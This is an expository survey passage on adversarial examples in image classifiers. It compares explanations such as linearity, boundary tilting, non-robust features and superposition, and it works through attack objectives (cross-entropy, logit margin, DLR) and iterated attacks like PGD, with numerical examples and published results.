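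The RBF network lost nearly all its confidence when fooled, while the maxout network stayed confident. The results were similar on 10,000 images of Gaussian noise. The maxout network assigned more than 50% probability to some digit for 98.35% of them, a softmax classifier without hidden layers for 59.8%, and the RBF network for none. A linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the data, so linearity can explain confident wrong predictions there, but not why the deep maxout network did worse than the purely linear classifier.

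Linearity might also explain transfer. A perturbation only has to point roughly along a network's gradient to raise the loss. If networks trained on the same data all resemble one linear classifier, the same perturbation should also push them towards the same wrong class. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by attacking a deep maxout network and showing the resulting images to the softmax and RBF classifiers. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF and maxout networks, the figure was 54.3%. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11%.

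The softmax figure supports the hypothesis, but the RBF figure is also far above chance. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour. The digits could also cause some of the agreement, since a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity does not explain every mistake the models share.

### Linear classifiers that resist

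Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, first objected to the argument that high-dimensional inputs make linear classifiers vulnerable. The shift that an attack causes in a linear score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the clean score, as long as weights and pixels keep the same distributions. They enlarged MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, added slight noise and trained a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had 2.7% error. Getting 99% of the test images misclassified took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attacker gained no advantage from having about fifty times as many pixels.

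This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which the sign step's advantage over random noise grew with the square root of the number of pixels. Adding pixels increases the attack's effect relative to that of noise, but not necessarily relative to the signal.

Their second objection was a linear SVM with no adversarial examples. In this toy problem, the left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

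Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary can tilt along directions in which the data vary little or not at all. Suppose an image has two pixels, the first equal to 1 or −1 depending on the class and the second always 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ classify all such images identically. Flipping the label takes a change of 1 under the first score, but under the second, changing both pixels by a little over 0.09 is enough. Because the second pixel never varies, this tilt does not reduce accuracy on the data. Even if the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt, few labels change. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of points.

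On the real 3s and 7s, regularisation controlled the tilt, which Tanay and Griffin measured as the angle between the SVM's weights and the difference between the two classes' average images. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Perturbations for strongly regularised SVMs were visible and looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. For weakly regularised SVMs, they were faint and noisy, like the one added to the panda. Tanay and Griffin therefore guessed that adversarial examples in deep networks come from overfitting.

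One of their own results doesn't fit this well. After they normalised each pixel, the SVM they tuned for best accuracy had a tilt of about 86 degrees but a test error of only 1.2%, so a strongly tilted classifier can evidently still generalise well.

### Image size and the single step

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, kept the linear explanation but corrected its arithmetic. The 2014 estimate of the shift, εmn, grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the average weight m stays the same. In practice, networks start training from random weights with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to a unit, so that signals keep the same scale from layer to layer. A typical weight then has size 1/√d, and the shift is

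ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

They proved that the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which determines the first-order increase in loss under a max-norm attack, grows in the same way for a wide class of fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. The proof covers only networks at initialisation. In their experiments, the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but strong regularisation reduced and eventually removed it.

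The enlarged digits are consistent with this theorem. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so as the image gets larger, the clean score stays about the same size while the attack's shift grows. A trained SVM's weights line up with the difference between the classes, so its clean score grows too.

Experiments on trained networks fall between these two cases. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) used image datasets built to isolate the effect of resolution, which ranged from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Over that range, the average squared change per pixel in untargeted attacks fell about fifteenfold on one dataset, VegSeed, and less than sixfold on another, Food-30. The √d law would predict a 39-fold fall if nothing else changed. Higher resolution made these networks easier to attack, but less than the theory for untrained networks suggests.

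Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved something stronger, that one step usually changes the answer. Their network is

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aₗ ψ(wₗ·x)

where the sum runs over k hidden units and ψ is the activation function. Each aₗ is 1 or −1 at random, and each wₗ is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1. The input x has d values and length √d, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

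With high probability, f(x) is at most of order 1 and its gradient has roughly constant length. The main part of the proof shows that the gradient also barely changes within any distance much shorter than √d. The function is therefore nearly linear around x, and a step of constant length along the gradient changes its sign. That step is about 1/√d times as long as the input. For an input the size of an MNIST digit, this ratio is 1/28, multiplied by a constant that depends on how certain the result should be.

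For smooth activations, the theorem requires the width k to be subexponential in d. For ReLU, k must be at least about d·log²d and well below exp(d^0.24), so the case of ReLU networks about as wide as their input remains open. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives a similar single-step result for a broader range of activations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the question for convolutional networks.

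Bubeck and colleagues describe their theorems as a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. The theorems do confirm it for random networks, although the attack step uses the gradient itself rather than its signs. Trained networks can behave differently. For example, adversarial training can produce networks that withstand one step but not several, as Bubeck and colleagues note.

### Perturbations that predict the label

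*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that an adversarial perturbation often carries real information about the label. The earlier explanations treat it as a meaningless pattern that a good classifier would ignore.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker adds the worst allowed δ to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

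Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and perturb the image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. To a person, the new labels look wrong.
4. Train a new classifier on the relabelled images alone, and test it on untouched test images with their true labels.

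| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row has the lowest accuracies but is the strongest evidence. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will label the test dogs as cats, so its correct answers must come from the perturbations. The random-target row is slightly weaker evidence because traces of robust features can leak into the new labels, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh showing that a network can gain a little accuracy from them.

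In a converse experiment, they built training images that kept, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial robustness, so robustness depends on the training data as well as the training method.

This account explains transfer without assuming that networks resemble linear classifiers. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so one perturbation can affect them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The architectures that learned most from these images also misclassified the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often.

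The relabelling result is hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's guess about overfitting, because a network would not learn to recognise new photographs from the quirks of another, overfitted network. The result is compatible with linearity, since the data can determine which faint patterns predict a label, while near-linearity lets an attacker find those patterns with one gradient.

Some adversarial examples are of a different kind. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a new network cannot learn to classify well from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions the word "useful", arguing that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should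 be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

### Features that share directions

A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers. At most 512 directions in that layer can be at right angles to one another, so some class directions must overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary images, where few features are active at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others. If three of them are fully active, they add a false signal of 0.15, but an attacker who raises all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5. This is the 2014 argument about many small changes adding up, applied to features instead of pixels.

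Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them, so vulnerability here means reconstruction error rather than a wrong label. When the features were made rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

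Nobody can count the features of a real network directly, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activity from a few active entries in a large learned set. The autoencoder rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which they interpret as less superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) object that untested differences between the networks could produce the same result.

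In ResNet-18's last stage, FGSM raised the average number of active features only from 126 to 128, while projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated attack, raised it to 351. Superposition therefore seems to describe iterated attacks better than it describes FGSM. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also found that adversarial training can increase rather than reduce the number of features when tasks are simple and capacity is ample.

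In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested a small linear classifier that compresses its input to m dimensions and then identifies which of k classes has the most evidence. They derived the best ℓ2 perturbation for any pair of classes from the network's weights and compared it with the perturbations that PGD found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions gave 0. This match is limited evidence for interference, because the derived perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which a gradient attack on a linear network ought to find whether or not features overlap.

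Two other tests are better evidence. In the first, the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions settled at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, making this another linear model without them. Stevinson and colleagues could recompute the true class after each attack, so they did not count perturbations that changed it. The second test measured how often attacks transferred between separately trained networks. Transfer succeeded 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network could arrange its directions differently, and 98% of the time when correlations forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

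Results on real images are weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack affected the other classes. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Shi and colleagues report that robustness stayed low and roughly flat across these networks. Attacks still worked when the overlap in the last layer had mostly gone, so that overlap can't be the whole cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

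### Classes that fill the image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, return to networks' confidence on noise. They started from random images and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability, then measured how many dimensions the resulting images spread across. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. If the region a network assigns to each class extends in almost every direction, any image is likely to lie near every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

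Their geometric model shows the trend but doesn't match the scale of actual attacks. It replaces a class region with an ellipsoid, and the squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. The remaining distance is about 7, while a max-norm attack with ε = 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74.

These accounts partly answer different questions, so several can be true at once.

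| Account | Observations it explains | Observations it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | One gradient step often works, and wrong labels persist as ε grows | Some linear classifiers resist small perturbations |
| Boundary tilting | Equally accurate linear classifiers can differ greatly in vulnerability | Perturbations made for one network teach another to classify clean images |
| Non-robust features | Attacks transfer, and networks learn from relabelled images | A single step is often enough, and some adversarial examples do not transfer |
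| Superposition | Small effects add up inside a network, and transfer depends on how networks arrange features | Networks stay vulnerable when their class directions barely overlap |
| High-dimensional class regions | Networks label noise confidently, and less robust networks have larger regions | Different models choose the same wrong class |

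## 2013 to 2020: objectives for attacking a class label

An attacker needs a definition of a wrong answer, and a classifier's labels provide one. An untargeted attack succeeds when the network gives x + δ any label other than the correct one, y. A targeted attack succeeds only when the network gives it the wrong label t that the attacker chose.

Both are yes-or-no tests, which give a gradient nothing to follow. Attackers therefore optimise a smoother quantity, the misdirection objective, and check the label afterwards. FGSM uses the cross-entropy loss J:

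- **Untargeted step:** x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))
- **Targeted step:** x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, t))

The untargeted step raises the loss on the correct label, while the targeted step lowers the loss on a label the attacker chooses. Xu and colleagues describe the targeted step as one step of gradient descent on that loss.

The loss doesn't always determine whether the predicted label is correct. If the correct class has a probability above 1/2 (a loss below 0.69), the label must be right. If its probability is below 1/k, where k is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the label is wrong. Between these thresholds, the label can be right or wrong. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this range covers losses from 0.69 to 6.91.

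### The cross-entropy gradient

In terms of the logits, the loss is −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)). Differentiating it gives

∇ₓJ = Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1[i = y]) ∇ₓzᵢ

where 1[i = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The correct class has the coefficient p_y − 1, which is negative, so following the gradient lowers its logit. Each wrong class has the coefficient pᵢ, so the gradient favours raising the logits of the likeliest wrong classes. For a targeted attack, t takes the place of y and the minus sign in the step reverses everything.

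When the network is confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and all the coefficients nearly vanish. Taking out a common factor shows what remains:

∇ₓJ = (1 − p_y) · (Σ qᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y), with qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − p_y)

The sum now covers only the wrong classes, and qᵢ is each one's share of the remaining probability. These shares always add up to 1, so only the factor 1 − p_y has to shrink as the network grows more confident in the correct class. The expression in brackets is the gradient of a smoothed gap between the wrong classes' logits and the correct one. *MMA Training* (2018), which proposes a way of training robust networks, points out that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of cross-entropy.

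FGSM keeps only the signs, so in exact arithmetic the shrinking factor 1 − p_y does not weaken it.

A targeted attack starts from a better position because its chosen class usually has a tiny probability at first, so the coefficient p_t − 1 is close to −1 and the gradient is large. The gradient shrinks only once the chosen class becomes likely. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) describes this shrinking as a problem for attackers who want the chosen class far ahead of the others, so that the image also fools other networks.

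### Two steps on three classes

Take a linear classifier with four inputs and three classes, whose logits are weighted sums of the inputs plus constants. The weights are

- class 1: (1, −1, 1, 0)
- class 2: (−1, 1, 0, 1)
- class 3: (0, 0, −1, −1)

Suppose the clean input has logits of 2, 1 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the gradient of the loss is

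−0.33·(1, −1, 1, 0) + 0.24·(−1, 1, 0, 1) + 0.09·(0, 0, −1, −1) ≈ (−0.58, 0.58, −0.42, 0.15)

Its signs are (−1, 1, −1, 1). The same calculation for the loss on class 3 gives (0.42, −0.42, 1.58, 1.15), and the targeted step subtracts the signs. With ε = 0.25 and no limits on the range of the inputs, the two steps have these results:

| Step | δ | Logits | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | Class 1 |
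| Untargeted | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) | 1.25, 1.75, 0 | Class 2 |
| Towards class 3 | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | 1.25, 1.25, 0.5 | Classes 1 and 2 tie |

The untargeted step succeeds. For a step of size ε, it gives logits of 2 − 3ε, 1 + 3ε and 0, so it works for any ε above 1/6. The targeted step fails, although it reduces the loss on class 3 from 2.41 to 1.66. Its logits are 2 − 3ε, 1 + ε and 2ε, so class 3 passes class 1 once ε exceeds 0.4 but does not pass class 2 until ε exceeds 1.

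Weakening class 1 also strengthens class 2. At ε = 0.6, the targeted step gives logits of 0.2, 1.6 and 1.2, so the classifier predicts class 2. Changing the first two inputs less, with δ = (−0.25, 0.25, −0.6, −0.6), gives logits of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.2, so the classifier predicts class 3. Some perturbation reaches class 3 for every ε above 0.5, which is half the threshold for the sign step.

That successful δ is not at a corner of the box. An untargeted attack on a linear classifier maximises a convex loss, so there is always an optimal point at a corner. A targeted attack minimises the loss instead, and the minimum can be anywhere in the box, so a sign step, which goes to a corner, can miss it.

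### When the sign becomes zero

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the network's confidence but not the label. If every weight and constant in the example were 10 times larger, the logits would be 20, 10 and 0. The largest entry of the untargeted gradient would fall from 0.58 to 0.0009, but the signs, and therefore the step, would stay the same.

If they were 200 times larger, the logits would be 400, 200 and 0. The two wrong classes would have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷ and 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which are too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use, so the computer would store them as 0 and p₁ as exactly 1. Every coefficient in the gradient would then be 0. The sign of 0 is 0, so FGSM would return the image unchanged, even though an ε just above 1/6 would still be enough to fool this classifier.

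Part of the gradient disappears much sooner. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so once the correct class's logit leads by about 17, its probability p_y rounds to 1. Its coefficient in the gradient, p_y − 1, becomes 0, while those of the wrong classes stay nonzero. The attack then still pushes the wrong classes' logits up but no longer pushes the correct one down. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies rounding and underflow (numbers too small to store) as the main sources of error in cross-entropy attacks.

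In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier by Atzmon and colleagues at ε = 0.031. Nearly every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and even 100 sign steps were ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change any prediction, made the same attack far more successful.

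### ImageNet and the least likely class

The untargeted step doesn't control which wrong label the classifier gives. This hardly matters with ten digits, but many ImageNet classes are similar to each other. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) considered it uninteresting to make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They instead targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for the clean image, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane.

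That attack took many small steps. The same three researchers tested a single-step version in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They attacked Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and measured ε on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

| Attack | ε | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.6% |
| FGSM | 2 to 32 | about 63% to 69% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 2 | 69.2% |
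| Same | 4 | 72.8% |
| Same | 8 | 72.8% |
| Same | 16 | 70.5% |

The network already misclassified more than a fifth of the clean images. If FGSM corrected none of those, it changed the label of 53% to 60% of the images the network had classified correctly. This is well below the roughly 99% for linear classifiers in 2014, but the images here were much harder and ε was far smaller.

Increasing ε also helped the attacker very little. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* tested FGSM on all 50,000 validation images. The smallest ε halved the accuracy, and larger values reduced it almost no further until ε = 32. Accuracy fell nearly to zero at ε = 128, but by then people couldn't recognise the images either.

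All of these error rates count any wrong label as a success, even when the step aimed at a particular one. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner applied a stricter test in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. For each image, they searched for an ε at which one sign step would produce the target label, and recorded a failure if no ε worked.

| Images | Any wrong label, or the easiest | A random wrong label | The hardest or least likely label |
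|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 2% | 0% |

The 100% for ImageNet is consistent with the earlier error rates because Carlini and Wagner could pick a different ε for each image. They needed an average ε of only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one grey level. The few successes with random labels needed 0.064.

So although the formula targets the least likely class, the step almost never produces that label, even though it makes Inception v3 wrong about 70% of the time. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used single steps to make classifiers assign noise to a chosen class. They warned that success might fall with more classes, because the step could accidentally raise a different one. This happens with class 2 in the three-class example, and on ImageNet it could happen with any of the 998 classes other than the true and target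 classes.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found a second use for the least likely class. They trained networks on attacked images with their correct labels, then attacked the trained networks in the same way. When they used FGSM for both the training images and the later attack, the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
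|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

An attack that raises accuracy by 12 percentage points is not working. This happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In logistic regression, the simplest case, FGSM adds one pattern to every 3 and its reverse to every 7. A network trained on enough of these patterns can classify the image from the perturbation and ignore the digit.

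Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image when the attack used the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack did not. They found that the effect disappeared with attacks that do not use the true label. It also disappeared with attacks that take repeated steps, presumably because their perturbations vary more and are harder to recognise.

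They rechecked the adversarially trained MNIST network of 2014 and found that it also leaked labels, but only 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3, where leaking was worst. The ordinary errors caused by the attack had hidden the effect. They advised replacing the true label in single-step tests with the network's own prediction, as CleverHans does by default.

### The logit margin

Carlini and Wagner went after the loss itself. They wanted an objective f that is zero or less exactly when the network gives the label t, so that reaching the threshold and succeeding would be the same thing. They compared seven candidates and preferred

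f(x + δ) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − z_t, 0)

which is the lead of the strongest other class over the target, measured in logits. It falls to zero when the target catches up. In a variant, the attack continues until the target leads by a chosen amount κ, which produces more confident mistakes.

The untargeted version, as Croce and Hein write it, is

CW = maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ − z_y

and it is positive exactly when the label is wrong. In the three-class example it rises from −1 to 0.5 after the untargeted step. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, with no probabilities in it, so confidence can't shrink it to zero.

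Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST in a minimum-distance attack with random target labels. The logit margin always succeeded, at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but at an average distance of 4.35, about 25% larger. The same margin computed on probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, but based on their figures I would rank the probability margin lower, because it often found no adversarial example at all.

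They attribute this to the difficulty of balancing two goals with a fixed weight c, since a minimum-distance attack minimises the distance plus c times the objective. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the clean image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial one. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end, when the distance term has little effect. This explanation fits objectives made of probabilities better than it fits cross-entropy, whose targeted gradient is large at the start.

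FGSM needs no such balance, so it gains less from the change. In the three-class example, the margin and cross-entropy give identical steps, whether the attack is untargeted or aimed at class 3. The margin protects a single step from rounding, but the attacker can't tell from it that class 2 is about to overtake.

The margin has a drawback too, because it counts only the highest-scoring wrong class and its gradient jumps whenever that class changes. *MMA Training* found these jumps large enough to make training unstable and went back to cross-entropy, which combines the scores of all the wrong classes smoothly.

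### Removing the scale

The logit margin still depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling them all doubles the margin and changes no label. Croce and Hein argued that an extreme scale could in principle hide the gradient again, and proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z_π₁ − z_π₃)

Here z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the ratio unchanged. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −0.5, and so do 400, 200 and 0. Like the margin, DLR is positive only when the predicted label is wrong.

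The denominator in the DLR loss can make a sign step less effective. In the three-class example, the DLR gradient is (−0.75, 0.75, 0, 0.75), so a sign step does not change the third input. Changing that input would lower the correct logit, but it would also raise the third logit and shrink the denominator, and the two effects cancel. The DLR step therefore needs an ε above 1/5 to succeed, while cross-entropy and the plain margin need only an ε above 1/6.

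Croce and Hein compared the three objectives on 43 published classifiers built to resist max-norm attacks. The figures below give the remaining accuracy under one iterated attack with the same settings throughout, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The classifiers are by Pang and colleagues, Atzmon and colleagues, Zhang and Xu, and Madry and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
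|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.5% | 85.7% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 78.9% | 40.2% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 90.3% | 71.5% | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| Madry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 46.3% |
| Average of all 43 classifiers | not given | 54.8% | 50.4% | 50.5% |

Pang's classifier appears very robust under cross-entropy but has essentially no robustness under the margin or DLR. On Madry's, cross-entropy is slightly better than the other two. The margin and DLR are almost equal on average, but DLR's failures are milder. With the best settings for each, DLR was up to 21 percentage points stronger than the margin and never more than 5 points weaker. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that Croce and Hein assembled for testing defences, uses both cross-entropy and a targeted form of DLR.

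DLR needs at least three classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked two-class classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot, and encountered the same vanishing gradients. It dropped DLR's denominator, which leaves the logit margin, and the attack then worked.

Yu and colleagues object that the margin and DLR both discard some of the logits. They keep cross-entropy and divide the logits by the gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant. In the example, this turns 400, 200 and 0 back into 2, 1 and 0 and restores the lost gradient. Their newest version also multiplies the logits by a factor chosen to minimise the rounding error. They report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy, the margin or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

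### What a label gives the attacker

All these objectives rely on a reference label y that stays fixed as the input changes. The attacker takes y from the dataset or from the network's prediction on the clean image. The same y can be used for every perturbed image because the attacker assumes that no perturbation within ε changes what the image actually shows.

With k classes, there are only k − 1 wrong labels, so an attacker can target each in turn. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as just a faster, often less accurate substitute for this. Croce and Hein tested the targeted approach by using the DLR loss to target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attacks beat five untargeted runs in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 percentage points, though nine runs also take more computation than five. On MNIST, the untargeted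 attack usually did better.

Finally, a label has a boundary where a small change becomes an error. In the three-class example, the untargeted step gives logits of 1.52, 1.48 and 0 at ε = 0.16, where the classifier is still right, and 1.49, 1.51 and 0 at ε = 0.17, where it is wrong. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) builds this boundary into a minimum-distance attack by requiring a sign-reversed version of DLR to fall below zero. A reconstruction model has no such boundary, because its output can get gradually worse without ever changing from right to wrong.

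## 2016 to 2026: iterated attacks and masked gradients

Whatever the loss, FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the clean image. If the loss is nonlinear within the box of allowed perturbations, the step can end at a corner where the attack fails.

A made-up example with a single pixel shows how. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ gives a two-class classifier the loss

J(δ) = 0.5 + δ − 20δ³

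and that ε = 0.3. With two classes, the label is wrong once the loss passes log 2, or about 0.69.

| δ | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.3. The loss falls to 0.26 there, and the probability of the correct class rises from 0.61 to 0.77. An adversarial example exists at δ = −0.3, but the gradient at the clean input points away from it.

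### Many small steps

The obvious repair is to take a short step, measure the gradient again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Clip returns each pixel to within ε of its clean value and to the legal range. The step size α was one grey level out of 255. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough to reach the edge of the box. Against Inception v3, the method used finer perturbations than FGSM and caused more misclassifications, though it stopped improving at around ε = 48.

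On the one-pixel curve, steps of 0.05 take the attack to 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The slope is negative at 0.15, so the attack then alternates between 0.10 and 0.15 indefinitely, around a local peak on the wrong side. The loss there is about 0.58, much higher than FGSM's 0.26, but the classifier still predicts the correct label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it, adds a random start:

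1. Pick a random point in the max-norm box around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result onto the box. Under the max norm, this just means setting any pixel that has moved further than ε back to the limit. Clip to the legal range as well.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If time allows, start again from another random point and keep the most harmful result.

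The paper's printed formula takes the gradient at x every time, which would repeat the same step. The intended gradient is clearly the one at the current point.

From a random start at δ = −0.2, the one-pixel attack moves to −0.25 and then to −0.3, where projection stops it. At −0.3 the loss is 0.74 and the classifier mislabels the input. About 28% of random starts end there, so ten restarts would find the error more than 96% of the time.

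For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2 grey levels with ε = 8, taking 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test. Other papers do not use the names of iterated attacks consistently. Croce and Hein, for example, describe PGD as starting from either the clean image or a random point.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wanted PGD mainly as a part of training. Their goal was to find parameters θ that solve

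min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation in the box with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimum is training, which chooses the parameters that minimize this worst loss. Training on FGSM examples also fits the formula if the inner problem is replaced by its linear approximation.

To update θ, they compute the ordinary training gradient at the attacked image and treat δ as fixed, even though the worst δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and δ is the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network attacked with PGD. As evidence that the method works anyway, they report that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

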